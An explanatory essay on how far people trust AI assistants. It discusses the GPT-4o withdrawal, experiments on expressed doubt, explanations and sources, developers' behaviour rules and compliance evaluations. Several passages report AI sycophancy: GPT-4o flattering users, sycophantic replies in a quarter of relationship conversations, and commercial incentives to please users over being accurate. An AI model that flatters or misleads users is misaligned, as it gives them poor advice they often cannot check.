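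Improvement is also uneven. Suppose that ten of every 100 questions the student asks are about current prices, and the new model's two errors both fall among those ten. Its overall error rate is 2%, but it gets 20% of prices wrong. If she mostly asks about processors, she could go weeks without noticing a problem and then believe the first price it gives her.

### When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users knew, with GPT-5 and removed the older model from ChatGPT's menu the same day. OpenAI's own *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reported that the new model's answers were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error when both could search the web. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised expectations by comparing GPT-5 to an expert with a doctorate in any subject.

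Many users were upset anyway, complaining that GPT-5 was curt and cold and no longer did their work the way they were used to. OpenAI gave GPT-4o back to paying subscribers within days, and Altman said it was a mistake to suddenly remove a model that people depended on in their work. He also admitted that the software that chose between faster and slower versions of GPT-5 had malfunctioned on launch day, making it seem much less capable, so some of the early disappointment was due to that fault.

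In *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"* (2026), Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign to save GPT-4o. Some people were attached to the model because they had built it into their working routines, and others because they had come to regard it as a companion. Private complaints became a collective protest because users had no choice. The study can explain the protest, but not how many people felt the same way, since people who post under a campaign's hashtag are not typical users.

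The formula above treats performance as a single number, but for these users it had at least two parts. GPT-5 was more accurate but, to them, less warm. Someone who used ChatGPT to look up facts could be pleased with the change while someone who used it to talk over her day was disappointed. Some of what disappointed users missed may have been sycophancy, since OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to flatter people less and people tend to prefer replies that take their side. Their disappointment therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o gave better advice.

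The product's disappearance also revealed a dependence that ordinary usage figures can't show. A person who had spent a year learning how to phrase requests to GPT-4o, and which of its answers to double-check, lost much of the value of that knowledge overnight. Even if the new model was better in every way, she was for a while worse at judging when to believe it than she had been with GPT-4o.

OpenAI handled the final withdrawal differently, giving users about two weeks' notice. In late January 2026 it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates how common the attachment was, because only paying subscribers could choose the model, but it does suggest that most people had moved on. Some users protested again. In two weeks, someone who asks five questions a week would get ten answers from the replacement.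 If the replacement were wrong 2% of the time, she would have an 82% chance of seeing no mistakes before GPT-4o was gone. She could have started comparing the two in August 2025, when GPT-4o came back, but she would have needed a reason to spend six months testing a model she didn't want.

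## What brings trust closer to accuracy

Few people will spend months comparing a new model with the old one before relying on it, so researchers have looked for easier ways to bring trust closer to accuracy, by changing what an assistant's answers contain or when people see them.

A good remedy makes people follow less wrong advice without making them reject more right advice. General wariness makes them reject more of both. The shopper who answered 100 laptop questions gave up six right answers for wrong advice, accepted 21 corrections and scored 75. Suppose a warning makes her switch to the assistant's answer a third less often, whether it is right or wrong. She gives up four right answers instead of six, but she accepts only 14 corrections, and her score falls to 70.

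### Admitting doubt

An assistant could warn people about its weaker answers by expressing doubt. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) tested this with 404 Americans, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. Three of the four groups also saw July 2023 answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of which were wrong. For one group, half of the answers opened with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". For another, half opened with an impersonal one such as "It's unclear, but it seems like".

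| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI answers with no doubt | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person doubt on half the answers | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| Impersonal doubt on half the answers | 88.7% | 40.1% |

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people followed 52% of its wrong answers instead of 67%, and did no worse when it was right. Impersonal doubt had a smaller effect. People without the AI still did much better on the questions it got wrong, probably because they searched the web more often. They reported searching for 93% of questions, compared with 19% among people who saw the AI's answers with no doubt expressed.

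The researchers placed the doubtful phrases at random, so a doubtful answer was no more likely to be wrong than a confident one. A developer has to decide when doubt is worth expressing. In the first-person group, a doubtful phrase raised people's accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong (from 43.6% to 52.0%) and lowered it by 3.7 points when the AI was right (from 92.9% to 89.2%). On these figures, doubt helps on average if

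chance the answer is wrong × 8.4 > chance the answer is right × 3.7

which means a chance of error above about 31%. If an assistant that is wrong 5% of the time hedged every answer, its users would get about three more questions in 100 wrong. The threshold drops to about 4% if believing a wrong answer costs ten times as much as rejecting a right one, as it might with a drug dose. The exact thresholds are uncertain because they come from small differences in one experiment with an old system. But an accurate assistant clearly needs to be selective about when it expresses doubt. This seems feasible, since a model's own probabilities are a fair guide to its errors, and red highlighting on improbable numbers helped the car shoppers.

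The wording of an answer also affects how much people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers that began with different phrases. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences mean little. Still, developers can't assume that phrases with similar meanings, such as "pretty sure" and "pretty confident", will have the same effect.

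First-person doubt also made people less keen to use the system. Their average desire to use it was 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 among people who saw no expression of doubt, although their belief in its ability and honesty barely changed. Impersonal doubt did not reduce people's desire to use it (3.36).

### Explanations and sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations mostly make people agree with an AI's answer, even though the faulty argument behind a wrong answer should help them catch the mistake. The researchers gave 308 American adults eight hard factual questions each, with answers from a fictional assistant called Theta. They had prepared the answers in summer 2024 with ChatGPT and the search tool Perplexity, both running GPT-4o. Half the answers were wrong. Answers came with an explanation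 of up to 180 words, three links to sources, both, or neither.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(People agreed with so many wrong answers partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people got wrong in a pilot.)

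Explanations increased agreement with right and wrong answers alike. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suggest that this happens because checking an explanation takes effort, so people often treat its presence as a sign of competence and don't examine what it says. Kim and colleagues' data fit this account. When a wrong answer came with nothing else, people said they would ask a follow-up question 65% of the time, compared with 28% when it came with an explanation.

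Some people read closely enough to catch contradictions. One explanation claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, and better-written explanations would contain fewer contradictions.

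Unlike explanations, sources made people agree with more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Assistants nearly always explain their answers, so the most practical comparison is between the second and fourth rows of the table. Adding sources to an explained answer cut agreement with wrong answers by about six points and raised agreement with right ones by about two.

Whether an assistant should give sources without an explanation depends on how accurate it is. Sources alone protected people best from wrong answers, but people accepted more right answers when they had both sources and an explanation. On these figures, giving both is better for any assistant that is right more than about 57% of the time. With an assistant that is right 95% of the time, people would get about 77% of these questions right with both, 71% with sources alone and 65% with the answer alone. This assumes they would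 respond the same way to a much more accurate assistant.

Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link, and overall, participants clicked in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. When the AI's answer was wrong, those who clicked answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't, though people who click may be more careful anyway. The links led to real pages that were mostly accurate, but a link to a page that doesn't support the answer could make a wrong answer look well founded to anyone who doesn't open it.

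### Thinking before seeing the advice

Designers can also add steps that make people think for themselves before accepting advice. Researchers call these steps cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine, where a checklist or short pause can stop a doctor from settling on the first diagnosis that comes to mind.

Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestion. They asked 199 people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in photographs of meals and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI, which was not a language model, identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Of the others, some had to choose before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their choice, some had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and some had to click a button to see it.

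| Result for finding the ingredient | Suggestion shown at once | Choose first, wait or click |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% |
| Correct on all questions | 56% | 57% |

The extra steps cut over-reliance considerably but made no detectable difference to overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so a gain of 19 points on those should have raised overall accuracy by almost five points, but it rose by one. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on the questions where the AI was right. If so, the extra steps led people to reject more good advice as well as more bad advice. People with no AI still did best on the questions the AI got wrong, finding the right ingredient 49% of the time.

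People rated the designs with extra steps as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also trusted these designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, but both differences could be due to chance. The dislike makes sense because three in four of the AI's suggestions were right, so the extra work usually gained people nothing, and they could not tell when it would help. Across all the designs that used AI, people who trusted the AI more and liked it better did worse when it was wrong.

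The steps may also help some people more than others. Among participants who enjoy effortful thinking, the share who made the best possible swap when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. But both groups improved about equally at spotting the ingredient.

These results may not carry over to daily use of an assistant. De Jong warns that people who meet the same prompt every day may learn to dismiss it without thinking, as they do with security warnings. In one of de Jong's experiments, people engaged with the extra steps when they felt able to reason about the question, and otherwise relied on the AI. This seriously limits the steps' usefulness for consumer advice, because people often ask an assistant when they don't know where to start. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026),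 which tests such steps in AI-assisted writing, notes that too much disruption can harm performance. Switching a recommender system off at random also makes people choose for themselves, but is meant to preserve their knowledge of their own tastes.

### Letting people adjust the advice

Some remedies target under-reliance instead. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey returned to the problem of people who abandon a good forecasting model because it is imperfect. Participants allowed to adjust the model's forecasts chose the model considerably more often and earned more as a result. The size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered, so they seem to have wanted some control over the result, but not much.

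This is a good remedy when the algorithm is better than the person, as it was in those experiments, but it does not help people recognise a bad forecast. A shopper who can move a slider for "budget" or "battery life" may feel more comfortable with a recommendation, whether or not the retailer has ranked the laptops honestly.

The same problem affects the broadest evidence on reducing algorithm aversion. Capogrosso and colleagues pooled 89 effect sizes from 32 experiments and found an average effect of 0.23. If responses follow a bell curve, then about 56% of the time, a randomly chosen person who received one of these interventions would accept the algorithm more than a randomly chosen person who did not. Changes to the setting, such as describing the task in more objective terms, had the largest effect, at 0.55, or about 65% on the same measure.

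In these figures, greater acceptance counts as success. That is reasonable if the algorithm gives better advice than the alternative, but many of the methods would increase acceptance of a poor algorithm just as well. For example, Capogrosso and colleagues consider it promising to tell people how many others found the algorithm useful. A researcher can reserve that message for good algorithms in the laboratory, but any shop can put it on its website, even if its algorithm is poor.

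### Track records and prompt feedback

Showing people the correct answer soon after each decision helps them learn how reliable their adviser is. But Jones and colleagues' experiments showed that it can also make people believe a usually reliable adviser when it is wrong, so feedback on past answers is no substitute for checking the current one.

In Shaw and Nave's 2026 puzzle experiment with GPT-4o, the combination of payment and immediate feedback led people to override wrong advice more often without rejecting more right advice. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from payment. But real mistakes already cost consumers money, so feedback is the part a developer could add.

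For most consumer questions, somebody would first have to find the correct answers. A developer or an independent tester could do this for a sample of questions and publish the results by topic. In the earlier example, the assistant made two errors in 100 answers, both among the ten about current prices. If the student saw only the overall accuracy of 98%, she would have little reason to check any answers, but if she also saw that accuracy on prices was 80%, she would know to check those ten and would catch both errors.

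Remedies for biased advice are harder to judge because there is often no correct choice. For example, the "Sponsored" labels in the 2026 e-book experiment did more to help people spot promoted books than to change which books they chose.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers can also try to train assistants that don't encourage over-reliance or dependence. Two have published long documents on how their models should behave.

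OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) commits the company not to let its models be used for manipulation or for "undermining human autonomy". It also tells the assistant to express uncertainty and give users what they need to make their own decisions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that the company aims to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Avoiding sycophancy is a default behaviour of the model. A user can ask for a gentler tone, but the model should not abandon truthfulness or objectivity unless somebody explicitly tells it to.

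The Model Spec covers emotional dependence in a separate section on real-world ties, which OpenAI added in October 2025. Under that section, the assistant should not encourage isolation or emotional reliance on itself. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August 2026. The same update included clearer guidance on questions that rest on a false premise and on how assistants should relate to teenagers.

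Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has a more explicit rule. Reliance is acceptable if the person "would endorse" it "on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and Claude can simply provide it. The case is different if she has said she wants to improve her skills. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about her having other sources of support. Anthropic also tells Claude to avoid flattery and to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friend adds something to their lives, not out of compulsion.

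OpenAI judges a user's reliance on an assistant by whether the time she spends with it benefits her and whether it weakens her ties to other people, while Anthropic considers what she would want if she thought about it. The student who no longer compares specification sheets may be doing nothing wrong by either standard, since she may be happy to stop reading them.

Anthropic's standard is harder to apply when dependence has changed what the user knows. In Rafieian and Zuo's model, someone who always follows recommendations learns less about her own tastes, so she may approve of her reliance without knowing what she has lost. An assistant also has information about only part of a user's life, so it may be unable to tell whether she asks for help with every text message because she is busy this week or because she no longer trusts her own words.

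### Whether the models comply

OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) measures how closely they follow it, using 596 short test conversations that cover 225 points in the document. Another model graded each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and an answer counted as compliant if its median score was 6 or 7.

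| Model | Answers that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 72% |
| o3 (2025) | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant (2025) | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking (2025) | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant (2026) | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking (2026) | 87% |

Newer models generally did better than GPT-4o, partly because OpenAI tested the older ones on rules that it wrote after training them. GPT-5 Thinking scored highest, but it also did the grading, and a model may overrate answers similar to its own. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores weight every prompt equally, regardless of how important or common it is.

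We can learn very little about dependence from the scores. Each point in the document gets fewer than three test conversations on average, and Guo and Wolfe give no separate figure for dependence. A short conversation also can't show a pattern that develops over months, such as a user coming to rely only on the model for advice about her boyfriend, even if every answer it gives is impeccable.

An outside audit, *SpecEval* (2025), found similar levels of compliance in older models. It tested 16 models from six developers, using language models as judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, averaged 84% on Anthropic's constitution at the time. GPT-4.1, also from 2025, averaged 79% but did worse on some important rules, including those on advice in regulated fields. The two scores are for different rulebooks, so they don't show which model gives better advice.

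Evidence from actual use is less encouraging. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic's 2026 report *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, which found sycophantic behaviour in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was lower on other subjects, but people can rarely check advice about relationships.

Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should describe how they make models follow their published rules and report how well those methods work. Reporting on dependence would require following users over time, with their consent, and checking whether they can still do without the assistant.

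### When better advice is less popular

Developers that judge their models by ratings or repeat use have a commercial reason to avoid making them express doubt or disagree with users. People were less keen to use a system that expressed doubt in the first person, and they tend to give agreeable replies higher ratings. De Jong adds that a company that slows its users down may lose them to a rival that doesn't.

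An honest adviser may earn more in the long run, because a customer who discovers that she has been flattered or misled may leave instead of staying for years. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment partly supports this, since the extra-agreeable assistant was no more popular than the ordinary one.

A remedy can make people more accurate and also please them. When a right answer came without an explanation, adding sources raised people's rating of how well Theta had justified it from 2.6 to 4.5 out of 7, and raised their confidence in acting on it. Sources also made people more accurate.

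But none of these experiments followed customers for long enough to see whether honesty is good for business. It may not always be, because customers can reward accuracy only where they can see it. A developer may lose users who find a shop shut after being given the wrong opening time, but keep those who get agreeable but poor advice about a marriage. The protests over GPT-4o show that some customers will also fight to keep a model that flatters them more than its replacement does. Developers therefore have the least commercial reason to improve advice whose faults users can't easily see, which is where users most need protection.

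### The right to a feed without profiling

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to give users at least one version of each recommender system that is not based on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict what someone likes. A video app might offer the most popular clips in the country, or the latest posts from accounts the user follows. The platform can keep the profiled version as the default.

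Letting people choose a feed that isn't based on profiling does little if the app doesn't keep their choice. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to preserve that choice on Facebook and Instagram, after the digital rights group Bits of Freedom complained that the apps kept returning people to the profiled feed. If an app keeps switching people back, low use of the non-profiled feed would not show that they prefer profiling.

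People who switch to a chronological feed may not see better information. Around the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to feeds that showed the newest posts first. They reported in 2023 that these users saw more content from untrustworthy sources. The users also spent much less time on both platforms, which helps explain why a platform might not promote the option. Because the researchers assigned the feeds, the experiment can't show how many people would choose a chronological one. Spending less time on the platform may be reason enough to switch for someone worried about dependence, but someone who wants more accurate recommendations would still have to judge each post.
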